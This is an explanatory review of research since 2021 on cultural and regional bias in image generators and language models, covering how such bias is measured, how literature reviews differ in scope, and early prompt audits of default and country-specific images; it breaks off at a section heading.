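# Cultural and regional bias in text-to-image and large language models: the evidence since 2021

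## How the models work, and what "culture" and "bias" mean in this research

Cultural and regional bias in generative AI is the tendency of systems that produce images or text to portray some cultures and regions more often, more accurately or more respectfully than others. Research covers two kinds of system. A text-to-image model, such as DALL·E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion or the image function of Google's Gemini, produces an image from a written description called a prompt. A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text, as ChatGPT does. The research grew quickly after 2021, along with the image generators. Developers have since replaced many of the models that early studies tested, so a result applies to a specific model at a given date and may not hold for its successor.

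### From prompt to picture

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, gave Gemini a version of the prompt "a birthday party" with a country's name added. On its own, "a birthday party" doesn't specify a place, food, clothes or ages. A picture has to show most of these, so some part of the system has to choose them.

In many current systems, a language model makes the first choices about a picture by rewriting the user's few words into a long description before any drawing starts. This step is known as prompt revision or prompt enhancement. The Microsoft Lens Team (2026) call it standard practice in *Lens*, a detailed account of a recent image model. The enhancer described in *Wan-Image* (2026), a report on another image model, produces between 400 and 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers add the step because it improves the pictures. In *Qwen-Image-PE*,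 Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised one image model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule) from 54.36 to 62.17 by changing only the prompts. They trained their enhancer to improve lighting, composition, layout and detail. Culture was not a target, but an enhancer that turns "a birthday party" into a paragraph of visual detail can hardly avoid picking a cake, a room and a set of faces.

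The expanded prompt then goes to a text encoder, which converts words into lists of numbers that the image generator can use. In *Lens* the encoder is itself a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps (20 by default), each guided by the encoded text. It works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so one odd picture is weak evidence of bias.

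What the generator draws for "birthday party" depends on the captioned images it learned from. The Lens team used about 800 million, from public collections, private sources and synthetic images. They removed pictures that were small, blurred, watermarked or rated low by an automatic beauty score. Captions from the web are often short and sometimes wrong, so the team used another model, GPT-4.1, to write new ones in English, averaging 109 words. Regional differences can enter at any of these steps. If the captioning model describes jollof, a West African dish, only as "a rice dish", the generator gets the picture without the name. Language matters too. *Lens* accepts prompts in French or Chinese because its text encoder handles them, but its generator learned only from English captions.

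After this main training, the team tuned the model on 8,406 further prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini grading the results. At least five models can therefore shape a *Lens* image of a birthday party: one rewrote the prompt, one encoded it, one wrote the training captions, one graded the images during tuning, and one drew the picture. An auditor who sees only the finished image cannot tell which model was responsible for a detail such as the balloons.

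### Training a language model

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token. This teaches it grammar, facts and common associations, such as what usually goes with a birthday in the languages that supply most of the text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

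Zhang and colleagues used both parts of post-training to build their prompt enhancer. They first trained Qwen3.5, an already pretrained language model, to imitate detailed descriptions of well-designed images. The model then wrote a group of candidate prompts for each new request, and a judging model compared the resulting pictures side by side. Pretraining limits the information about a culture that a model can draw on, while post-training affects which of several possible answers it tends to give. Those tendencies depend partly on the preferences of the judge, whether a person or another model.

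### Culture by proxy

Researchers cannot measure culture directly, so they measure a cultural proxy, a stand-in they can count or compare. Few define culture first. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed 90 papers on language models and found that none gave an explicit definition of culture, so readers have to infer from each dataset what its makers meant by the term.

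Kiden and colleagues sort the proxies for culture into three groups. Demographic proxies describe people by nationality, region, ethnicity, gender, skin tone or name. Material proxies are things a camera could record, such as food, clothing, landmarks, musical instruments and vehicles. Non-material proxies include festivals, religious rituals, games, values and language. A prompt for a birthday party in Mexico involves all three, since "Mexico" is demographic, the food on the table is material and the celebration is non-material. The choice of proxy affects how well a model scores, because a model may draw a country's most famous building correctly but show the wrong person cutting the cake at a birthday party there.

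Country is the most convenient label because it fits into any prompt, often lines up with a language, and is how opinion surveys and population statistics are sorted. It also reflects real similarities, since people in one country tend to share schools, public holidays and laws. But it hides variation within countries and ties across borders. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, by region, religion, class and profession, and that caste seldom appears in the research because the list of attributes follows Western debates about diversity. They add that "the West" has the same fault as a label, since it contains as many different groups as anywhere else.

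Kiden and colleagues concede that their study design equates culture with nation states, and a small example from the study shows the problem. Gemini's picture of a person in Switzerland included Bavarian-style lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated the picture 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while a German-speaking one rated it 1. All three were judging "Swiss culture", but only the German speaker knew the costume well enough to see that it came from across the border.

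### Kinds of bias

In this research, bias means a pattern across many outputs rather than a fault in a single one. The table lists seven such patterns, with invented examples.

| Kind of bias | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed default | The default output, which is what a model produces when the prompt names no place or culture, favours one region | "A birthday party" gives a North American back garden in 95 images out of 100 |
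| Lower accuracy | The model gets details wrong more often for some cultures than for others | It draws a cake with candles faultlessly but turns Korean birthday seaweed soup into a green salad |
| Stereotype | A fixed, simplified trait attached to a group, whether flattering or demeaning | Children at every party in Singapore do sums while they wait for the cake |
| Exoticism | A culture appears through its most unusual or traditional features, as if they were everyday life | Guests at an office birthday in Osaka all wear formal kimono |
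| Cultural blending | Elements of one culture mix with those of another, often a neighbour | A family party in Lisbon has a Spanish flamenco dancer |
| Cultural flattening | A few features stand for a culture whatever the subject | Pyramids fill the window at every Egyptian party, and at every Egyptian dentist's |
| Cultural erasure | A group, its practices or its history is missing or much reduced | A prompt for a birthday among the Sámi of northern Norway returns a family with nothing Sámi about it |

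These patterns overlap. Showing office workers in kimono is exoticism, and if kimono appear in every picture of Japan, it is also flattening. Papers use different names for the patterns, and Kiden and colleagues, for instance, call blending "cultural misappropriation". A stereotype can be true of some people. Some children in Singapore surely do sums at parties, but it is a problem when a model shows hardly any who don't.

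Skewed defaults are the hardest of the seven to judge, because a prompt that names no place must still produce a picture of somewhere. To call the result skewed, a researcher needs a standard, which could be each region's share of the world's population, an equal share for every region, or the place where the user lives. The same images can be skewed by one standard and balanced by another. In workshops that Kiden and colleagues held, some participants accepted that a vague request needs a default and objected only that it was always Western.

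### Kinds of harm

A biased output may harm people in different ways, and each kind of harm requires different evidence. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms they describe into five categories. Three matter most here; the other two cover harm to relations between people and harm to society at large.

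Representational harm is the harm a system does by portraying a group in a way that stereotypes, demeans or erases it, even if nobody loses money or time as a result. Shelby and colleagues count portraying people in "overly reductive terms" as a representational harm, which is close to flattening.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Speech recognition is the standard example. One study found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for practitioners, also counts extra effort as this kind of harm. By that definition, if a baker in Kampala needs ten prompts to get a usable birthday poster and a baker in Leeds needs one, the system has served the Kampala baker worse, even though both end up with a poster.

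Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities, information or resources from a group, for example in hiring, housing or credit. A language model would cause allocative harm if it ranked job applicants lower because their university rarely appears in its training text.

Counting stereotypes in a thousand images can establish representational harm, but establishing that anyone lost a job or a customer would require tracing the effects of the images or decisions after they were used. When Kiden and colleagues applied these categories to their Gemini images, they reported representational harm, quality-of-service harm and possible harm to society. Their evidence for possible harm to society was what participants expected to happen, such as a Ugandan evaluator's fear that the pictures would put tourists off.

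### Scoring an image against a text

Much automatic scoring relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text or an image, arranged so that items with similar content get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow and compare two arrows by the angle between them. The cosine similarity of arrows u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

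cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places images and texts in one shared space so that they can be compared with each other. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of N pairs and adjusted two encoders, one for images and one for text, to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. Given a new picture and the words "a birthday party in Lagos", CLIP returns a number for how well the two match.

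A raw CLIP similarity of 0.3 is high, though it is easy to misread as low. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*, observed values from roughly 0 to 0.4 and multiplied them by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1. Their scores matched human judgments well for plain descriptions of photographs but less well for news captions, which require background knowledge, as cultural detail often does.

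Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's image-text pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. A ceremony whose name seldom appears there was less likely to be included, so CLIP may give an accurate picture of it a low score. Dataset builders also use CLIP to select training images. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of such filtering, notes that the large public image collection LAION was filtered with the original CLIP. The same gaps in CLIP's training data can therefore affect both what an image generator learns and how well its pictures score.

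### Measuring agreement between raters

When people do the judging, the matching question is whether they judge alike. Rater agreement is how far people judging the same item give the same answer, beyond chance. The usual measure in this research is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred (Do) with the disagreement that chance would produce (De):

α = 1 − Do / De

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

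*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two raters, Meg and Owen, mark ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. They used 14 zeros and 6 ones in total, and if those marks had been assigned at random, they would have disagreed on about 44% of the items. They actually disagreed on 40%, only slightly less than chance, so alpha is only 0.095. By the usual reading, given in *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024), an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.67 to 0.79 support tentative conclusions, and a negative value indicates systematic disagreement.

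Agreement on judgments of culture tends to fall well short of that. With about three raters per country, the average alphas that Kiden and colleagues report run from −0.06 for Nigeria to 0.53 for Pakistan. People who understand the question may still disagree about whether a picture of their own country is demeaning, as the Swiss did over the lederhosen. Alphas this low therefore don't necessarily point to careless raters or bad instructions, as they would if the question were whether a picture contains a cake. They are a reason to distrust the average score and to ask who disagreed with whom. High alphas need checking too. The Swiss raters reached 1.00 on stereotypes because they called every image stereotypical. With no variation in the answers, the formula divides zero by zero, and alpha is set to 1.00 by convention.

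## Literature reviews: what they include, exclude and find

More than a dozen literature reviews since 2024 have covered cultural and regional bias in generative AI, or a larger subject that includes it. A review's findings depend, sometimes heavily, on its inclusion criteria, the rules for deciding which studies count. For example, two of the reviews below cover bias in image generators, one with 36 papers and the other with 27, but only three studies appear in both.

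### Narrative and systematic reviews

In a systematic review, the reviewers first set the question and the criteria, then run documented searches of named databases and check every result against the criteria. Many follow a reporting standard called PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). The items in the *PRISMA 2020 Main Checklist* include specifying the criteria and naming every database and website used. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), a review of what AI researchers mean by "bias", lists the stages as identification, screening, eligibility and inclusion. Reviewers collect the search results and remove duplicates, discard the clearly irrelevant papers, read the rest against the criteria, and keep those that meet them. They also report how many papers they excluded, so that others can repeat the work.

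A narrative review relies more on the reviewers' judgment. They read around a subject, follow references that look useful, and stop when they think they understand it. This suits a young field without a settled vocabulary, because no search string will catch everything. A narrative review can show that a method, argument or problem exists, but it is poor evidence of how common any of these is in the literature, since nobody knows how the chosen studies differ from those left out.

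A systematic review can estimate what share of papers address a topic, but only among the papers that match its search terms. PRISMA is a guideline for reporting reviews, and following it doesn't correct for badly chosen search terms. A count of papers is also little evidence of how the models behave. If nine in ten studies concern gender, that shows researchers are interested in gender, but it doesn't show that image generators handle gender worse than they handle a country such as Ghana. Estimating the size of a bias from many studies would require a meta-analysis, which pools the numerical results of studies that measured the same thing.

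### The review by Kiden and colleagues

Kiden and colleagues reviewed the literature to collect cultural proxies for later workshops and image ratings. They asked how research on generative AI defines culture and how researchers had evaluated cultural representation in text-to-image models. They call their approach "broad, narrative and unstructured" but describe the search in more detail than that suggests.

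In January and February 2025, the reviewers searched Google Scholar for "text-to-image" and "AI image generation", pairing each with "cultural representation", "cultural diversity" and "bias". They then followed references and citations, which also led them to papers on language models. They included research in English from 2021 onwards that examined culture, diversity, bias or evaluation in image models, or that compared such models. They excluded papers concerned only with technical performance or visual quality, along with blogs, commentary and other non-scholarly writing. This left 27 studies, all from 2023 to early 2025.

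The review's table of proxies lists 14 studies that used material proxies, 12 that used demographic ones and 9 that used non-material ones, with some studies in more than one group. Food is the most common single proxy, with 10 studies, followed by clothing with 8; musical instruments have 1. The review's text, however, describes demographic proxies as the most common, probably because it includes 4 more studies that compared regions or countries, which the table doesn't list as demographic. Those would bring the demographic total to 16.

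Only three works appear in all three groups: the survey of language-model research by Adilazuarda and colleagues, which covers many proxies because it covers many papers; CVQA, a test for models that answer questions about pictures; and a 2024 study by Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues of how generative models portray non-Western cultures. The 2024 study is the only one of the three about producing images.

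Kiden and colleagues also sorted the studies by method:

| Method | How it works | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Structured benchmark | Software checks a large set of outputs for chosen cultural elements | 5 |
| Hybrid | Automatic scoring combined with human judgment | 15 |
| Community-based evaluation | Members of a culture interpret and discuss the outputs | 2 |
| Critical qualitative analysis | Close study of a small number of images, often with social theory | 5 |

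Hybrid methods, which combine automatic scores with human ratings, are the most common because each has a known weakness. Lili Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 study is one of the fifteen, found that automatic scores disagreed with what people saw and that human ratings were hard to repeat. Critics argue that adding raters doesn't help if the rating form still treats representation as something with a correct answer. Qadri, Diaz and colleagues (2025) call that view "technosolutionist and positivist" and propose long discussions of each image instead.

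The numbers in the table add up to 27, but *CULTURE-GEN* appears under two methods, so the table holds 26 different works. The missing 27th work may be a 2023 study of South Asia by Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, which the text discusses with the community-based work but which is not in the table. Three of the five entries under critical qualitative analysis are literature reviews. The other two, which examine images closely, are Park's study of whiteness as a default and de Almeida and Rafael's study of pictures generated from a single prompt, "imagine a religious person". Judging by titles, ten of the 26 works concern language models or models that interpret pictures. Excluding those and the remaining reviews leaves about 14 original studies of image generation.

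The 27 papers that Kiden and colleagues reviewed are enough for their purpose, which was to list proxies and get a sense of what evaluators neglect, but they are weak support for a claim about the whole field. Kiden and colleagues don't report how many papers their searches returned or how many they rejected, so "two of 27" is not an estimate of how often researchers consult communities.

### Other reviews of image generators

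For *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) started with the most-cited papers on "bias" and "fairness" in image models, then searched the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. They included preprints (papers released before peer review) because the field was new. Of the 36 papers they reviewed, 32 examined gender and only six examined what they call geo-cultural bias. Two of those six also examined gender.

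Starting from the most-cited papers favours subjects that became popular early. Cost may also matter. Researchers studying gender and skin tone could run existing software over thousands of generated faces, and half of the 36 papers used such classifiers. No comparable tool can check whether an image of a wedding looks right for Kerala. Three of the four studies devoted to geography or culture had people judge the images, which is slow and expensive.

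Elsharif, Alzubaidi and Agus (2025) searched several major databases for *Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Models* and selected 58 studies. Gender bias appeared in 53 of them, racial or ethnic bias in 42 and other social biases in 41. The totals overlap because the review treats cultural bias partly through its intersection with other kinds. This is reasonable, since a stereotype of Indian women is about both India and women, but it means that the 58 studies are not all comparisons between countries. *Bias in Text-to-Image Generative AI Models*, a PRISMA review of work on Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E from 2020 to July 2025, also reports mainly on gender and skin tone.

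### Reviews of language models

Reviews of language models find far more work on culture, partly because their search terms include the word itself. Adilazuarda and colleagues searched Google Scholar, two conferences and the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research on language technology. Their keywords included "culture", "norms", "values", "moral" and "ethics". They excluded work on speech and on models that handle images, and kept 90 papers from 2020 to 2024.

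*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent reviews. The reviewers combined papers they already knew with results from a keyword search of the ACL Anthology for the five years up to 2025. They used a language model to help filter the results, then read and labelled the more than 375 papers that remained. The review includes only papers that offer a new dataset or method for making language technology handle culture better, or for measuring how well it does so. It therefore excludes work that uses language models to study people, such as research on how two cultures use the same word differently.

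*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) is a narrative review of over 50 papers chosen as representative, and is explicitly not exhaustive. Bagheri Nezhad argues that adding languages to a model doesn't by itself make the model competent in the cultures of their speakers. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, chose 20 papers from that year's conferences by looking for words such as "culture", "bias" and "safety" in titles, and stopped on reaching a "sufficient count".

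The other reviews repeatedly cite two more surveys. Liu and colleagues thought the field lacked a shared idea of culture, so they divided it into what lies within people, between them and outside them, following the anthropologist Leslie White. Pawar and colleagues (2025) survey cultural awareness in language models, focusing mostly on the available datasets. Chakraborty and colleagues consider that survey the closest to their own, but more than half of the papers they review date from 2025 and came too late for Pawar and colleagues to include.

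| Review | Question | Databases | Dates | Criteria | Studies | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiden and colleagues | How does research define culture and evaluate it in generated images? | Google Scholar, plus citations | From 2021; search in early 2025 | English, scholarly, on culture or bias | 27 | Few studies combine proxy groups or involve communities |
| Elsharif and colleagues | How does cultural bias appear in image generators, and what reduces it? | Several major databases | Review from July 2025 | Analysis, evaluation or mitigation of bias | 58 | No standard measure and no fully effective remedy |
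| Wan and colleagues | How do studies define, measure and reduce bias in image generators? | Google Scholar and a preprint server, plus citations | Review from 2024 | Most-cited work first; preprints allowed | 36 | Gender dominates; only six papers on geography or culture |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues | How do studies of language models represent culture? | ACL Anthology, Google Scholar, two conferences | 2020 to 2024 | Language models only; no speech or images | 90 | No paper defines culture explicitly |
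| Bhandari | Do papers on cultural bias say what the bias is and whom it harms? | Nine conferences | 2025 | Title keywords, then relevance | 20 | Weak definitions and little analysis of harm |
| Bagheri Nezhad | Does covering more languages produce cultural competence? | Mainly the ACL Anthology and related journals | Review from March 2026 | Representative papers, by judgment | Over 50 | More languages are not enough |
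| Chakraborty and colleagues | Which cultural abilities do researchers target, and how? | ACL Anthology, plus manual additions | Five years up to 2025 | New dataset or method | Over 375 | New datasets far outnumber improvements |

### How the search terms change the result

Wan's and Kiden's reviews share three studies, *DALL-Eval*, *TIBET* and *ViSAGe*. Of Wan's six papers on geography and culture, only *ViSAGe*, a study of national stereotypes, is in Kiden's tables. This is odd, because Wan's survey is one of the 27 papers that Kiden and colleagues reviewed.

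One of the five absent papers is *Inspecting the geographical representativeness of images from text-to-image models*, which Basu, Babu and Pruthi published at a computer vision conference in 2023. It fits Kiden's criteria because people rated how well the generated images represented different countries. Its title contains "text-to-image" but not "cultural representation", "cultural diversity" or "bias", so none of the six keyword pairs would have matched it if the search covered only titles.

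However, Google Scholar normally searches the full text, and Basu's paper probably uses the word "bias" somewhere. Finding it among the many results would then depend on how Google ranked it and how far down the list the reviewers read. Kiden and colleagues did find the paper, since they cite it in their introduction. Their review includes *DIG In*, a study of geographical differences in generated images whose title lacks the same three terms, and nothing in the stated criteria explains why they included one paper and not the other. A systematic review would have recorded the decision, so a reader could have checked whether somebody rejected Basu's paper or simply left it off the list.

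*Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) discusses the "cultural POV" of text-to-image models, a phrase that also doesn't match Kiden's three terms. The paper is absent from Kiden's references, but a search for "cultural" in the ACL Anthology finds it. The same search would miss Basu's paper, which appeared at a vision conference and isn't in the Anthology. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their review may underrepresent research from outside the Anthology.

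As a search term, "bias" is both too broad and too narrow. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* began with 16,464 papers that had the word in their title, abstract or keywords. Only 63 came from ACL, one of the main venues for research on language models and culture, while 5,504 came from the digital library of the ACM, a computing society. A study of how a model draws Lagos may also use terms such as "representation", "geography" or "stereotypes" and never mention bias in its title. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) instead paired names of groups, such as "African American", with terms such as "text-to-image", and found 223 papers. This kind of search can find papers that don't mention culture, but the reviewers must think of every group name in advance.

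### Language, journalism and dates

Literature reviews normally include only papers in English. This is usually harmless, but a review of cultural bias can lose studies it needs, such as a Korean team's study of how models portray Korea, published in Korean for Korean readers. Kiden and colleagues used this rule but don't report how many studies it excluded. The review of the word "bias" used it too, and its first stage cut 16,464 papers to 14,355, but that stage also removed duplicates and papers from before 2001. The number of studies lost to the rule is therefore unknown, and may be small.

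Excluding journalism has a more visible effect, because reviewers who leave it out of their counts still rely on it elsewhere. Kiden and colleagues cite the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the Associated Press for the best-known failure of a diversity fix, in 2024, when Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Wan and colleagues open with a 2023 investigation by Nicoletti and Bass of Bloomberg, which found that over 80% of the "inmates" drawn by Stable Diffusion had dark skin, but the investigation isn't among the 36 papers they review. It is reasonable to keep such reports separate, since news organisations don't always publish their prompts and images. But reporters can test a model within days of its release, while academic papers take months. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* combines a systematic review of research with a separate analysis of how public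 media and reports frame the subject.

Kiden and colleagues started their review at 2021 because text-to-image models took off around then, but they found nothing to include from 2021 or 2022. OpenAI only opened DALL·E to everyone in 2022, and studies of it took time to write. Adilazuarda and colleagues list several papers on culture and language models from those two years, which a search built around image generation wouldn't find directly. Kiden and colleagues also cite a paper by Zaino, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa on translating images from one culture to another, and date it 2023, although it first went online in January 2022.

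The reviews' end dates exclude more papers than their start dates do. Chakraborty and colleagues counted over 700 papers with "culture" or "cultural" in the ACL Anthology in the two years before March 2026, and Kiden's search ended before most of the 2025 papers appeared. All four reviews of image generators described here stop by July 2025, so they contain no evidence about image models released since then.

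### What the reviews find

The reviews agree on the direction of the bias. Adilazuarda and colleagues report that almost all the papers they reviewed found language models to be biased towards Western culture or English, or to perform better on them. Elsharif and colleagues add that even the benchmarks for image generators favour Western perspectives. This agreement is some evidence of bias, because separate teams reached the same conclusion in many languages, but it also partly reflects how the studies were set up. A typical team builds a dataset for a neglected region and compares the model's score there with its score for the United States, and a team that found no gap would have less to publish. The agreement makes a Western bias likely in the models those teams tested, but it doesn't show how large that bias is.

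To estimate the size of the bias, reviewers would have to pool results from studies that measure different things. Wan and colleagues found that benchmarks and metrics varied between studies, and Elsharif and colleagues still found no standard a year later. Two studies may both report a Western bias when one counted white faces and the other asked people whether a street looked like home. An average of their results would have no clear meaning.

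The studies cover a narrow range of culture. In Adilazuarda's set, 37 papers used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both. The reviewers also compared the papers' subjects with a list of 21 areas of meaning in which culture influences word use. The papers fell mostly into four: emotions and values, food and drink, social and political relations, and basic actions and technology. Researchers had largely ignored others, including kinship, time, animals and the house. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a similar pattern for pictures, where datasets cover food, clothing and landmarks well but gestures or tone of voice hardly at all.

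Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Bagheri Nezhad, surveyed 105 benchmarks and found them concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and whole nations. Translation adds to this concentration. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) reviewed 33 models that handle text and images in several languages, along with 23 benchmarks for them, and found that about two thirds of the benchmarks relied on translation. A translated benchmark can test whether a model gives Czech and English speakers the same answer to a question, but not whether a Czech speaker would ask it.

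Researchers have mostly studied the models from outside, by sending prompts and comparing answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no culture papers that examined a model's internal workings. By 2026 Chakraborty and colleagues could cite a few, but they still call the approach underexplored. The shortage of such studies limits what researchers can conclude about causes, since two models may give the same stereotyped answer for different reasons.

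Researchers have also done much more to measure systems' cultural abilities than to improve them. Chakraborty and colleagues counted more than 100 contributions of datasets on cultural knowledge, more than 60 on cultural safety and more than 50 on behaviour that fits a culture's values. For each of these abilities, they found fewer than 20 contributions that improved a system. They recommend that researchers work on the existing tests before building more. New ways of scoring systems are scarce in some areas. Research on cultural knowledge in images and video produced about one new evaluation system for every fifty datasets, compared with about three for every ten in research on cultural values. Of the papers that improved a system, 82% worked on a single ability, so there is little evidence on whether, for example, a model that learns more facts about Ghana also becomes more polite to Ghanaians.

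Following a 2020 review by Blodgett and colleagues of 146 papers on bias in language technology, Bhandari checked whether each of 20 papers defined bias, identified the people affected and explained how it hurt them. One of the papers, by Naous and Xu, measures how far models favour Western names and things in Arabic and English, but according to Bhandari it never explains why that is harmful or to whom. Bhandari concludes that the literature fails to define bias or identify those affected, which goes further than the review's own notes support. In those notes, Bhandari credits several papers with a concrete definition and a named community, including one by Singh and colleagues, who found that 28% of a widely used knowledge test depends on cultural knowledge. The notes better support the criticism that few of the papers trace what happens to a user after the model gets something wrong.

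## Prompt audits: what image generators show by default and for named countries

A prompt audit sends many planned prompts to a model and counts what comes back. The best-known audits of image generators, from 2022 and 2023, tested DALL·E 2, early versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney. Several audits from 2026 cover later systems.

### How an audit works

In a prompt audit, the auditor writes a sentence with gaps, such as "a photo of a [house] in [Nigeria]", and a list of words to fill them. The auditor runs each finished prompt many times, because the random starting noise makes every picture different. People or software then label the pictures, and the auditor compares the labels with a reference, such as census figures. If two prompts differ by one word, a consistent difference between their pictures comes from how the system handles that word.

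Labelling the pictures is the step that takes the most work. People can tell whether a kitchen looks like the ones they know, but they get tired, so studies that rely on them use few pictures. For *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) recruited 540 people and showed each of them only two default pictures of a kitchen from each model. Software can label any number of pictures but makes mistakes. Some auditors skip labels and use embeddings from a model such as CLIP to measure how similar two sets of pictures are. This takes little work, but a similarity of 0.9 doesn't show what the pictures have in common.

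A generated person has an appearance but no actual gender, ethnicity or nationality, so no label can be strictly right. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, avoided fixed labels. They made 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that combined words for ethnicity and gender, and used software to sort these by appearance into 24 groups. They then checked which groups the pictures of 146 professions fell into. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, described faces as light- or darker-skinned instead of White or Black.

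### The choice of reference

Whether a set of pictures counts as biased depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a model generates 100 pictures of birthday parties from a prompt that names no place, and raters put 60 of them in Asia and 10 in each of four other regions. The table compares this result with rough shares of world population (leaving out Oceania), with equal shares, and with an app's hypothetical users. The last row shows how many pictures would have to change region to match each reference exactly.

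| Region | Pictures | World population | Equal shares | The app's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 60 | 59 | 20 | 10 |
| Africa | 10 | 19 | 20 | 5 |
| Europe | 10 | 9 | 20 | 25 |
| Latin America | 10 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| North America | 10 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Pictures to move | | 9 | 40 | 55 |

The model does fairly well when its pictures are compared with world population, except that it draws too few African parties. It draws too many Asian parties if each region should get an equal share, and too few North American ones if the shares should match the app's users. The right comparison depends on its purpose. World population makes sense for a claim about whom the pictures represent, but a company that wants users to get a suitable picture at the first attempt would care more about where those users live.

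*Bias in Generative AI* (2024) audited portraits of workers and found a similar pattern. More than half of the people in the Stable Diffusion portraits looked Asian, which is far above the Asian share of the American workforce (about 7%) but not far from Asia's share of the world's population. Only 5% looked Black. The shortage of Black workers is the stronger finding because 5% is low by either comparison. Black people make up 12.6% of American workers, and Africa alone has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

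Early audits mostly compared images of occupations with American labour statistics, because these cover many jobs and are broken down by gender and race. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, warn that a model can match these figures and still be unfair, since the real workforce is skewed too, and that the figures describe only the United States. An auditor who compares images of "a nurse" with statistics on American nurses assumes that a prompt without a country is about America, the same default that auditors of geographic bias criticise in the models.

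### Unnamed places in the founding audits

Basu, Babu and Pruthi asked people in 27 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well generated images reflected their own surroundings. The images came from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion and showed ten common nouns (city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen). Half the prompts named the rater's country and half named no place. When the prompt named no place, the average score was 2.39. Only the United States (3.35) and India (about 3.2) averaged above 3, while Greece and Japan had the lowest averages, at about 1.9.

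India's score doesn't fit neatly with the usual account of a Western default. Scores tended to rise with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) and had almost no correlation with income per head (−0.03). But the sample is a poor test of income, because the team looked for raters in 88 countries and found too few in most of the poorer ones, with two in Nigeria, one in Pakistan and none in Egypt or Ethiopia. South Africa was the only African country left in the study. Averaging the scores also obscures large differences between nouns. Raters in the US and Canada gave DALL·E 2's default houses 3.95, while raters elsewhere gave them 2.09.

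In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures of each of several household objects from a plain prompt, and further sets with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added. They then used CLIP, rather than human raters, to find which set each plain picture most resembled. The North American set was the closest match for 100% of backyards, 99% of front doors and armchairs, and 96% of kitchens. There was no European set, so a European kitchen would probably have counted as North American.

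Naik and Nushi compared default pictures of everyday situations, such as weddings, parks and meals, with pictures of the same situations in 12 named countries. These were the two most populous countries on each of six continents, including Europe. The defaults of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion were generally closest to the pictures for the United States, Australia and Germany, and farthest from those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. This fits a Western default better than a purely American one.

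A weakness of both similarity studies is that the model also drew the pictures that stand for each place. If Stable Diffusion draws Nigeria as a caricature with a dirt road in every scene, a picture of an ordinary street will score as dissimilar, even if the street could be in Lagos. CLIP may also be a poor measure of how well a picture matches a place. Basu and colleagues checked whether CLIP and their raters favored the same picture in a pair. They matched 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Basu and colleagues also tried to predict a picture's score from the most similar picture already rated, and the predictions were worse than predicting 3 every time. The raters' scores are therefore the better evidence for a skewed default, even though they come from few pictures and mostly from richer countries.

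### Named countries in the founding audits

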